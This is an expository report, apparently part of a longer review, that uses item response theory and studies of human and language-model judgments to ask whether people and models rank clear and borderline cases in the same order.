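Predicting borderline verdicts from clear ones only works if a person and a language model put cases in roughly the same order. If people find a canoe more vehicle-like than a skateboard, for example, the model should too. Exam designers similarly need to know whether a question that is hard for one group of students is also hard for another, and they have developed statistical tools to check this since the 1950s.

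### Judges and cases on one scale

Most of these tools belong to item response theory, which places test takers and questions ("items") on a common scale. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. A person with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. Someone whose ability exactly matches the difficulty has a 50% chance. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and 4.6 units to 99%. Statisticians call these units logits.

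The two-parameter model gives each question its own discrimination a, which controls how steeply the chance rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 2, one extra unit of ability raises the chance from 50% to 88%. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use this model to calculate how much each answer reveals about a test taker. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single right or wrong answer is P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the item's information:

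I = a²P(1 − P)

Information peaks at a²/4, when P is 0.5. When P is 0.99, it is only 0.0099a², about 1/25 of the peak. About 25 questions that someone answers one way 99% of the time therefore provide as much information as one question that the person is equally likely to answer either way.

The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. When a is 1, a hundred evenly balanced questions give a standard error of 0.2 logits, and a hundred 99% questions give one of 1.0. The margin of error in the second case is about 2 logits either way, so a judge who appears evenly balanced on a doubtful case might really accept it anywhere from 12% to 88% of the time.

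Hofmann and colleagues used the formula to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions from the results of 102 language models. They then tested other models on the questions that were most informative at each model's level. On MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, this method predicted performance elsewhere better and with less noise than random selection did, using a fiftieth as many questions.

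The figure of 1/25 still overstates how informative clear cases are. It is based on the assumption that a rare odd answer reflects the judge's position on the scale, so that a strict judge rejects trucks slightly more often than a lenient one. But an odd answer can also be careless, like those of Tobia's respondents who said that a vehicle was not a vehicle. If 4% of answers are coin flips, a 99% item carries only about 1/73 as much information as an evenly balanced one.

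### Category membership as a test score

The same mathematics can describe yes or no verdicts that have no answer key. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, treated membership of a category like a test, with the probability of a yes given by

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β − θ)))

Here β is how well the item fits the category, θ is the person's threshold (low for a lenient person), and α sets the steepness of the curve for the whole category. If calling an item a vehicle is treated like getting an exam question right, a car is a very easy item and crutches are a very hard one. A parachute's fit is close to the average person's threshold. In McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, 52% of students called it a vehicle, and 30% changed their answer a month later.

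The researchers asked 250 psychology students in Belgium whether 24 items belonged to each of eight categories, including furniture, fish and sports. Another 40 students rated how typical the items were, from 1 to 7. The typicality ratings played no part in fitting the model, but they correlated with the estimated positions β at between 0.94 and 0.98. The model also reproduced how often people went against the majority:

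| Typicality of the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers against the majority, observed | 2% | 8% | 28% | 37% | 27% | 8% | 2% |
| Answers against the majority, predicted | 2% | 7% | 28% | 36% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Answers against the person's own likelier answer, predicted | 2% | 7% | 23% | 26% | 21% | 7% | 2% |

As a stricter test of fit, the researchers generated 100 artificial datasets from the fitted Rasch model for each category and checked how often the artificial data fitted worse than the real data. The ideal is about 50%, and the results ranged from 46% to 76%. For the two-parameter model they ranged from 81% to 96%, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting. The three other standard comparisons were less favourable to the Rasch model, and the two-parameter model did better on two of them for every category.

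Verheyen and colleagues compare the peak of 26% in the table's last row with McCloskey and Glucksberg's finding that students changed up to 22% of their answers, but these are different quantities. Someone who departs from their likelier answer with probability q will give different answers in two sessions with probability 2q(1 − q). An average q of 26% therefore implies that people change between 26% and 38% of their answers, depending on how q varies. The observed 22% is lower, and an earlier study with the same items found about 18%. Some students may have remembered their first answers. People may also have settled opinions about particular items, which a single scale can only represent as chance.

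Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, found evidence of such opinions when they reanalysed the same 250 students' answers. They used a statistical model that divided the students into groups, each with its own ordering of the items. One ordering was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, but the other five categories needed more than one. For sports, students who judge by effort should rank hiking above darts, while those who judge by rules and competition should rank darts higher. Even this fairly uniform group of students did not share one ordering for every word, although the single-scale model had passed its test of fit.

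Leniency also carried over only weakly from one category to another. The highest correlation between students' thresholds in any two categories was 0.34, for furniture and tools. If language models are similar, knowing how strictly a model applies the word "vehicle" would be little help in predicting how strictly it applies "medical advice".

### Predicting position from features

A Rasch model estimates where a canoe lies on the scale from people's answers about canoes. It cannot place an object that nobody has judged. The psychologist Gerhard Fischer's linear logistic test model goes further by explaining each item's position through its features. A version that Verheyen and colleagues describe for categories is

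β = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ε

where each x records a feature, each γ is the weight of that feature, and ε covers whatever the features miss. For an exam question, the features might be the number of steps and the length of the text. For "vehicle", they might be a motor and wheels.

Suppose that two judges both start at −4 and have a threshold of 0. The first adds 3 for a motor and 5 for wheels, while the second adds 5 for a motor and 3 for wheels. With α at 1 and no error term, the judges accept four objects this often:

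| Object | Motor | Wheels | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | yes | 98% | 98% |
| Crutches | no | no | 2% | 2% |
| Bicycle | no | yes | 73% | 27% |
| Helicopter on skids | yes | no | 27% | 73% |

The two features are either both present or both absent in cars and crutches, so these cases reveal only the sum of the two weights, which is 8 for both judges. An office chair would separate the weights, but it also differs from a vehicle in other ways, each of which adds another unknown weight.

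With suitable features and enough varied cases, this method could predict verdicts on unfamiliar objects for people and models separately, and show which features each relied on. The published evidence for categories is weaker than it first appears. When Verheyen and colleagues put typicality into the equation, it explained 90% to 97% of the variation in the items' positions, but typicality is itself a human judgement about the category. The result therefore doesn't show that features such as motors and wheels could predict those positions.

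### Cases that shift for only one group

Two groups can differ in overall leniency and still rank cases in the same order, but they can also disagree about particular cases. Exam designers tell these apart by testing for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering the same question correctly. In judgments about categories, it occurs when equally lenient people in two groups have different chances of saying that the same case belongs to the category.

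Suppose a rule forbids giving medical advice. Half of people think it covers a question about a headache after a long flight, and 27% think it covers a question about how to sleep better. A set of language models applies the rule more broadly, with an average threshold one logit lower. If nothing else differs, about 73% of the models should say that the rule covers the headache question and 50% that it covers the sleep question. But if half of people and only 27% of the models think the rule covers explaining a doctor's letter, the models' rate is two logits below the 73% that their lower threshold predicts. Telling the models to read the rule more narrowly would widen the disagreement on this case.

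*Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* (Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms, 2019) applied this method to 1,868 Belgian adults, comparing those under 62 with those aged 62 or over. It used the same words and items as the 2010 study. Older people were reliably more lenient about what counts as a fish or a vegetable. On average, about 2.9 of the 24 items in each category functioned differently for the two age groups. In simulations that assigned people to two groups at random, the figure was 0.02. Among women matched for education, the older group accepted more things as fish overall, but the younger group was more likely to accept jellyfish and plankton.

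The positions of the items in the two age groups correlated at more than 0.99 in every category, despite real disagreement between the groups about an eighth of the items. The correlation may also hide differences within each age group, because the averages could match almost perfectly even if individuals in both groups disagreed about the order.

Language models show much larger shifts when only the language of a question changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of translated questions with that of the English originals. On average, 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, functioned differently in another language, as did 31.8% of items in MMLU. The typical shift across both benchmarks changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The order in which a model finds cases difficult in English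 may therefore not hold for the same model in Swahili.

Adding the same number to every position and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone cannot show whether a model is stricter than people or places every case slightly lower on the scale. To look for shifted items, testers therefore usually choose some anchor items that they assume work the same way for both groups. Clear cases make poor anchors on their own, even though everyone agrees on them, because each one carries so little information about leniency. A tester who used only clear cases would locate the models' threshold very imprecisely, and might then mistake a difference in leniency for a difference about particular cases.

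### What students find hard

Several recent studies directly compare what people and models find hard, mostly using exams, where millions of answers show which questions are hard for people. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten language models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, estimate how difficult 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, were for students on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared these estimates with official figures from an item response model of students' answers.

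With the best of several prompts for each model, the rank correlations, which compare only the order of the questions, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The models also underestimated the questions' difficulty, by about one point in most cases and about three points for o3. Adding a constant to the estimates would easily correct this error but would not change the order. Without such a correction, every model did worse than a simple rule that gave each question the average difficulty, which had a typical error of 1.19 points, compared with 1.40 to 2.25 for the models.

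The models worked from English translations and written descriptions of the pictures, which may have made their estimates less accurate. The rank correlations were only about 0.05 lower on questions with pictures, so pictures were probably not the main problem. In mathematics, students found questions with pictures somewhat easier than those without, while the models rated the two kinds about equally hard.

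Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, which used a US-style college admission test of reading and writing. They had models label questions as easy, medium or hard and tested the labels on 217 of them. GPT-4.1 was right 61.8% of the time. Its rank correlation with the true levels was 0.60, and its weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises confusing easy with hard more than confusing easy with medium, was 0.578. Among the exam studies, this is the strongest support for the idea that people and models rank questions similarly by difficulty, although ConvBERT, a much smaller language model they trained on about a thousand labelled questions, reached a kappa of 0.625.

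The newer models did worse. At its default setting, GPT-5 labelled none of the 65 hard questions as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled only three. Wang and colleagues suggest a curse of knowledge, in which a model that answers everything easily cannot predict what students will struggle with. GPT-5's rank correlation was still 0.457, while its kappa was only 0.198. So it ordered the questions moderately well but set its thresholds for "medium" and "hard" much too high.

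In a separate test on 1,338 questions, Wang and colleagues partly corrected this by telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student. Its kappa rose from 0.136 to 0.433 and its rank correlation from 0.379 to 0.496, though its ordering was still far from the students' own. A similar instruction might help a model that applies a rule too strictly or too leniently.

All these estimates are models' predictions of what students find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that such estimates agreed more closely with other models' estimates than with the real difficulties, so the models tend to make the same errors in predicting what students find hard. It also reports that larger models were not reliably better.

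Another test uses the models' own errors. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between the questions people consider hard and those models get wrong, but evidence from other studies is mixed. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Park and others gave exam questions to 65 language models and fitted a Rasch model to the answers. The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.35 with those for people. Brant and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others in which difficulties estimated from a varied group of models correlated highly with the human ones. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. Models also tend to resemble one another more than students do, which narrows the range of estimated difficulties.

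### What judges find hard

Judging the quality of a text resembles applying a vague rule more than answering an exam question does. Cong, Hahn and colleagues studied such judgments in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), using 1,600 short summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

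The researchers fitted an extended Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the language models' ratings. It describes the odds of a rater giving the next higher score instead of the current one:

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the strictness of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, and τ is how hard it is to move up from score c. The researchers used these to calculate each rater's expected score. They call the average distance between the actual and expected scores residual hardness. If the expected score for a summary's coherence is 3.8 and three equally strict raters give it 2, 4 and 5, the distances are 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2, and the residual hardness is about 1.1. A high value means that raters scored the summary erratically even after allowing for its quality and their own strictness.

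People and language models agreed moderately about the quality of the summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but residual hardness for the two groups correlated at only 0.09. When the researchers used only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. A tester therefore could not infer from the agreement on quality that people and models would find the same summaries hard.

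The correlation of 0.09 is probably too low, because an average of three experts' distances is noisy and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Noise is less likely to explain the differences between dimensions. Cong and colleagues called a rating hard if its residual hardness was above the median for its group of judges. By that standard, 74.7% of the consistency ratings were hard for the models and 50.8% were hard for people. For coherence, 34.8% were hard for the models and 57.3% for people. These models seem to have had particular difficulty checking whether an article supports every claim in a summary, whereas people differed more about whether a text is coherent.

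The researchers could partly predict from the text which ratings would be hard for the models but easy for people. Given one such rating and one other, a simple statistical model could tell which was which about 63% of the time. For ratings of consistency, the clues included numbers and negations in the text. A developer could use similar clues to decide which verdicts a person should check, although 63% is not much better than guessing.

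Language models agree with one another to some extent about which cases are hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 open models grade students' short answers to science questions and estimated from the models' errors how hard each answer was to grade. Difficulties estimated separately from two halves of the models correlated at about 0.79. On the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, the most robust model's accuracy was 16.6%, partly because the researchers defined the hardest answers as those that the same models got wrong. They did not estimate how hard the answers were for human graders, so the result doesn't show whether people and models find the same answers hard.

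These studies support the view that people and models rank quality, and on some tests difficulty, in roughly the same order. They give much weaker support to the more specific assumption that people and models find the same cases hard. None of the studies covered category words such as "vehicle", for which people order cases unusually consistently. Models might do better on these than on exams, since they would be judging the cases themselves instead of guessing what students know.

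### Where the tools break down

Most uses of item response theory with language models score each answer as right or wrong, which causes problems with borderline cases. Suppose a tester marks "not a vehicle" as correct for the canoe because 55% of people said so. If the more capable language models tend to call it a vehicle, fitting an item response model will give the canoe question either extremely high difficulty or low discrimination.

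In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for faulty questions by flagging those on which better models were less likely to give the official answer. They fitted a four-parameter model, which allows for lucky guesses and a maximum success rate below 100%, to the answers of 114 language models on about 21,000 benchmark questions. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The method is useful for cleaning a benchmark, but a borderline case can look much like a mistake in the answer key, so removing every flagged question would also remove some of the borderline cases that this report is about.

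Modelling yes and no answers, as Verheyen and colleagues did, requires no answer key, but it still assumes a single scale within each group of judges. That assumption failed for five of their eight categories. If a model judges vehicles by their motors and people judge them by their wheels, a single estimate of the model's leniency would average over cases where it is too strict and cases where it is too lenient, so the estimate would change with the mix of cases in the test.

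Having few independent judges is also a problem. Verheyen and colleagues had 250 people. If a is 1 and the thresholds are already known, 250 judges who split evenly on a case estimate its position with a standard error of about 0.13 logits, compared with 0.63 for ten language models. If five of the ten models accepted the mobility scooter, the true rate for models of that kind could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%.

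Even that calculation assumes that the ten models are independent, and models that share training data or derive from the same earlier model are not. Land and Bikel left out any model whose pattern of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking the same model a question many times does not create new respondents. Repetition can show how consistently one model classifies the mobility scooter, but not how language models in general would classify it.

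## What happens to agreement as human consensus falls

Researchers can also test this more directly by sorting cases by how many people agree about them and measuring how well models match people at each level of consensus. Agreement will certainly fall somewhat on doubtful cases, because people also agree with each other less on them, so a drop in a model's agreement with people means little until we compare it with how much people agree with each other. Clear cases are useful for choosing a model only if the models that do best on them also do best on doubtful ones.

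### From near-perfect to near chance

The best-known study of this kind, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), predates ChatGPT. In natural language inference, a judge reads a short description and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 verdicts on each of 4,645 items from three existing test sets. From two of the sets, they chose only items on which the five original annotators had split three to two. In one item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people called this definitely correct and fifty chose "neither".

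Earlier language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, matched the majority answer on about 90% of the items people agreed on most. On the items people agreed on least, most of the models scored below 60%, and some did no better than guessing.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that models differ from people, because one more person would also match the majority only half the time on an item that splits people evenly. Nie and colleagues used a stricter human standard. They asked another 100 people about 200 items from each set, and the two groups' majority verdicts matched on 97%, 94% and 86% of the items. The best models scored 85%, 79% and 64% on the full sets. A group of 100 has a large advantage over a single person on this measure. If people in general split 60 to 40, the group's majority will choose the more common answer about 97% of the time, while a single person will choose it only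 60% of the time. The group is a fair standard for a model that is supposed to predict what most people think, but too strict for one that is supposed to answer as a person would.

The new verdicts also showed that five annotators give a poor estimate of consensus. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and three of the original five annotators called it definitely correct that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neither". The majority verdict changed on 25% of the items in one of the two contested sets and 32% in the other, so some cases that look borderline after five verdicts are in fact clear.

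Newer models' "incorrect" answers are still mostly on questions where people may also disagree, according to a 2024 study by Madaan and others quoted in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025). Larger models' spread of answers was closer to people's, but the difference was still much larger than the difference between two groups of people.

Current models show a similar drop when they choose between the senses of a word. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,861 words in context, each with its list of senses from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all chose the right sense about 95% of the time, but they scored only 65% to 68% on 307 hard items, which implies about 97% on the rest.

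Three professional lexicographers had reviewed the hard items independently, so the models can be compared directly with people. On average, two lexicographers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.600, and a model agreed with a lexicographer at 0.551. The difference is small but statistically significant, so agreement did fall slightly further for the models than for the experts. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers found the hard items. They looked for words on which strong models disagreed with the existing answer key, which favours items that models get wrong.

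It also identified a few cases that were clear to people but misled every model. In a sentence about a "180-page negotiation text", all three lexicographers took "negotiation" to mean the activity of negotiating, while all three models took it to mean a discussion intended to produce an agreement.

### Comparing a model with another coder

Political scientists often classify large numbers of texts by hand, following written instructions called a codebook. This is close to applying a rule. Nakamura and colleagues compared how people and models classified texts using the same instructions. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it contained negative campaigning or discussed climate change as a security issue. The three researchers and 13 models each coded every text separately, and the researchers did not discuss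 difficult cases.

The researchers set aside one coder at a time and counted a text as clear if the other two agreed on it and ambiguous if they disagreed. They then measured how often each model agreed with the coder who had been set aside. In the seven studies where the coders agreed more reliably, average agreement across models fell from 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, it fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

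These figures are easy to misread, because three coders choosing between two labels can only be unanimous or split two to one. Suppose Ann and Ben say yes and Cat says no. Setting aside Ann or Ben leaves two coders who disagree, so the text counts as ambiguous, and the coder set aside is in the majority. Setting aside Cat leaves two coders who agree, so the same text counts as clear, even though Cat disagreed with both of them. The "ambiguous" figure is therefore the rate at which models agree with a two-to-one majority, and the "clear" figure includes every comparison with a lone dissenter.

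We can roughly undo this mixing. The coders' agreement rates imply that they split on about 19% of the texts in the more reliable studies and 37% in the less reliable ones. After we remove the dissenting coders from the "clear" figures, models agree with the coders on unanimous texts at similar rates, about 93% in the first group and 90% in the second. The main difference is that the less reliable studies had about twice the share of texts that divided people.

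It is harder to say whether a person would do better or worse than the models' 66% on the split texts. The remaining coders cannot be the human baseline, since by definition they disagree and exactly one of them always matches the coder set aside. A fourth coder would be a fair comparison. When three people split two to one, a fourth sides with the majority as often as any two people agree. That is 58% of the time when the consensus level is 70%, and 68% when it is 80%. We would expect a fourth coder to also score 66% if typical consensus on the split texts was about 78%, but three verdicts per text are too few to show whether it was.

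Agreement over all the texts gives a better comparison. In the more reliable studies, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among the coders and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between each model and the coders. In the less reliable studies, it was 0.28 among the coders and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between each model and the coders. Both ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model. As people agreed less with each other, the models' agreement with them also fell, but no further than people's agreement with each other. The coders had no training or practice together, and a trained team would probably have agreed more, giving the models a higher benchmark.

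A small check with specialists avoids the problem of sorting texts by the coders' own verdicts. Five political scientists with doctorates each coded 20 texts from one of two studies. The researchers had chosen the texts without looking at any human verdicts, taking half from those on which the models agreed most and half from those on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. This is the best evidence in this study that people also disagree on the texts that models disagree on, although it rests on only 40 texts.

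### Gaps that grow with disagreement

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the spread of people's answers with the spread of a model's. They used 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters had given 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. A model first retold each post so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had commented on it, and measured the gap between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the commenters' share.

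The gap between the models and the commenters was small where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and it grew as consensus fell. Near an even split, it reached about 0.34 for OpenAI's models. In such cases, even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

Part of this rise is built into the measure, because even a judge who always gives the majority verdict departs further from people's spread of answers as they become more divided. The next table compares such a judge with a second group of 32 commenters, who would differ from the first group only by chance:

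| Consensus level | Gap for a judge who always gives the majority verdict | Expected gap for a second group of 32 people |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The last row relies on Russo and colleagues having almost the same number of dilemmas at each level of agreement. OpenAI's models had an average gap of 0.25 over all the dilemmas, the same as the imaginary judge who always knows the majority view. They did better than the judge near an even split (0.34 against 0.45), so they must have done slightly worse on the dilemmas where people agreed more, with an average gap of about 0.23 against 0.20.

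The models did much worse than a second group of commenters, and the difference was largest near an even split. Both comparisons are fair, but they measure different things. A person with settled opinions who answered the same dilemma 32 times would also have a large gap on divided cases, but that wouldn't mean they misunderstood the dilemma. The gap matters if a developer wants the model to represent the range of people's views.

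The measure also depends on how random the model's answers are. When the researchers turned off the randomness, GPT-4o-mini's average gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34, although its view of the dilemmas had presumably not changed.

One way to get a spread of answers is to ask several models. Russo and colleagues' panel of models had an average gap of 0.22, slightly smaller than that of any single model. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) retests Nie and colleagues' items with a panel of 32 models that each give one label. It draws 1,000 items from each of the three sets, with roughly equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

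Another way is to vary what the model considers. Russo and colleagues collected the values that commenters mentioned for each topic, such as honesty or compassion, and gave the model a different sample of them each time it answered. The average gap fell to 0.08, and in the most divided dilemmas it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. However, the values came from the same comments that the models had to match, so this was not a test on new dilemmas. The gap of 0.05 is also smaller than a second group of 32 people should achieve, unless the divided dilemmas had far more comments than average.

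### A gap that grows with agreement

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) found the opposite trend. It compared advice from four small models with the most popular human reply to each of 11,565 posts on a Reddit relationship forum. The forum's users are quick to recommend a break-up. On a score based on words about leaving and staying, the top replies averaged 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40.

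The gap between the top replies and the models was larger where commenters agreed most. In 153 posts, many of them about abuse or infidelity, at least 70% of the replies used the language of leaving. The top replies to these posts scored 0.87, and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. Van Nuenen calculates that the gap widened from 0.17 to 0.34 as the required share of such replies rose from 50% to 90%. Gaps computed directly from the scores are larger, averaging 0.28 over all posts and 0.41 over the 153, so the exact size is uncertain.

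If clear cases can produce the largest disagreements, every view discussed so far has a problem, because they all start from agreement on clear cases. However, the study counted only consensus on leaving, so a post on which everyone advised staying and talking would not have qualified as high-consensus. In this sample, "more consensus" therefore means "more people said leave", and any model that generally says so less often than people do will show a gap that grows with consensus. The models' average score was 51% of the human score over all posts and 53% on the 153 high-consensus posts. A model that used the language of leaving half as often as people do, regardless of consensus, would produce nearly the same pattern.

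The models also gave free-form advice instead of a verdict, and van Nuenen used word lists to measure how far it leaned towards leaving. The lists seem to capture the general direction. When two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies, they agreed on which reply leaned more towards leaving in all 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference. But the lists cannot distinguish a model that favours staying from one that favours leaving but does not state this in its advice.

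There are signs that models and the forum can agree that a situation is harmful and still disagree about what to do. On 891 posts, all four models classified the situation as harmful when asked what kind of problem it was, but their advice scored 0.39 on leaving, compared with 0.64 for the forum. Asking the models to reply as a member of the forum reduced this gap by 38%. Testing the models' classifications of clear cases would not have revealed the difference in advice.

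### Whether the best models stay the best

A developer could use scores on clear cases to choose a model for borderline ones if the same model does best on both. The developer may not need to predict that model's exact agreement rate on borderline cases.

The appendix of a study on hidden bias allows a small test of this. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, needed a model that could read another model's reasoning about, say, a loan application and judge whether it gave a particular factor as a reason for the decision. Repeating that the applicant belongs to a certain religion does not count, but treating it as a point in their favour does. The line between mentioning and relying on something is not always easy to draw. Two of the researchers labelled 100 examples and recorded how sure they were, which gave 79 clear cases and 21 uncertain ones. Five of the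 models they tested made this many errors:

| Model | Errors on 79 clear cases | Errors on 21 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 7 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did equally well on the clear cases, but Claude made twice as many errors as GPT-4.1-mini on the uncertain ones. GPT-5-mini was the worst on clear cases but third best on uncertain ones. These results might suggest that how models rank on clear cases doesn't predict how they rank on uncertain ones.

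The sample of 21 uncertain cases is too small to show that Claude's true error rate is higher than GPT-4.1-mini's. Claude got 10 wrong and GPT-4.1-mini got 5, but if their true error rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still occur about 20% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as separate samples). A paired test could be more sensitive because both models judged the same cases. It would give its strongest result if Claude got wrong every case that GPT-4.1-mini did, plus five more. Even then, the chance of all five differences falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Reliably detecting a true difference between error rates of 24% and 48% would take about 60 uncertain cases per model if the samples were separate.

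The evidence that agreement falls from clear to uncertain cases is stronger. GPT-4.1-mini made 4 errors on the 79 clear cases and 5 on the 21 uncertain ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For Claude, the probability is below 0.1%. But again, people may have done no better. The two researchers' kappa of 0.737 implies that they disagreed on about 13 of the 100 examples. If most of those were among the 21 uncertain ones, the researchers disagreed there about as often as the models made "errors".

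The word-sense study has more hard items, but still too few to compare the models reliably. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the full test (95.6% against 95.2%) but lower on the hard items (66.1% against 68.1%). Neither difference is significant, and Philippov and colleagues calculate that with 307 hard items they could easily have missed a true gap of up to seven points.

Nie and colleagues' older results contain a clearer reversal, though it depends on the measure. The large version of RoBERTa matched the majority verdict most often in both of the contested sets, and DistilBERT, a small model, matched it least often. But DistilBERT did best in both sets on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a model's probabilities with the spread of people's answers. This is probably because DistilBERT tended to give all the answers similar probabilities, and the measure heavily penalises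 confidence in an answer that few people chose, rather than because DistilBERT was better at identifying disagreement. In one of the sets, assigning equal probability to every answer beat all the models. A model can therefore appear to reflect human disagreement because it spreads its probabilities widely on every case, including the clear ones.

In these studies, scores on clear cases or on all cases identified models that were much weaker than the rest, such as Mistral 7B in the political texts. The studies provide little evidence about whether such scores can rank strong models on borderline cases, because the strong models' scores were too close together and there were too few borderline cases.

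### When the wording decides

Some disagreement on borderline cases may come from how the tester asks the question. A judge with a settled opinion who answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?". Huang (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collecting about 1.35 million answers from ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly tended to answer no to both questions. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased on that comparison, but a test with neutral labels showed it preferred whichever verdict was affirmative.

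These effects were concentrated in dilemmas where the model itself was close to undecided. Huang describes the pattern with a logistic curve. If θ is the model's opinion of a course of action, from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), the chance that it endorses the action under the two wordings is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

where m is how far the wording pushes the answer and s is how gradually the model moves from no to yes. Suppose that m and s are both 0.2. When the model is exactly undecided, it endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. When θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%.

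A tester who used only clear cases would barely notice that the wording mattered. On a borderline case, asking the opposite question could turn a disagreement with people into agreement. Huang measured how close each case was to the point where the model's own answer changes, which may not be where people divide. But Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern when people disagreed. For most models, small changes to the instructions altered more classifications among texts that had split the coders than among texts the coders had agreed on.

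A fairly simple remedy is to let the models state their decision in their own words. Huang also did this, and had two other models record which course of action each answer chose. These two models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The opinions obtained this way correlated at about 0.87 with those from detailed ratings, so the models did have fairly stable views that a single yes or no question could hide. In any of the studies above that asked for a fixed label, the format may have caused some of the fall in agreement.

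### Clearer rules and coarser categories

Rewriting a rule may clarify cases that are borderline because of its wording. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with one of their 14 studies, in which coders decided whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Under the original codebook, the three coders had split on 54 of the 100 texts. The researchers wrote clearer definitions, listed what to include and exclude, and explained what to do with mixed cases. The coders and the 13 models then classified the texts again.

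Krippendorff's alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with the coders more than before, with several reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

The coders' improvement may be somewhat inflated, because they were the researchers themselves, applying rules they had developed to texts they had already seen. But the models had no memory of the first round, and most of the recent ones also improved. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from gaps in the codebook that people and models had filled in different ways. The result is encouraging for developers, who can rewrite their rules, but it comes from a single codebook.

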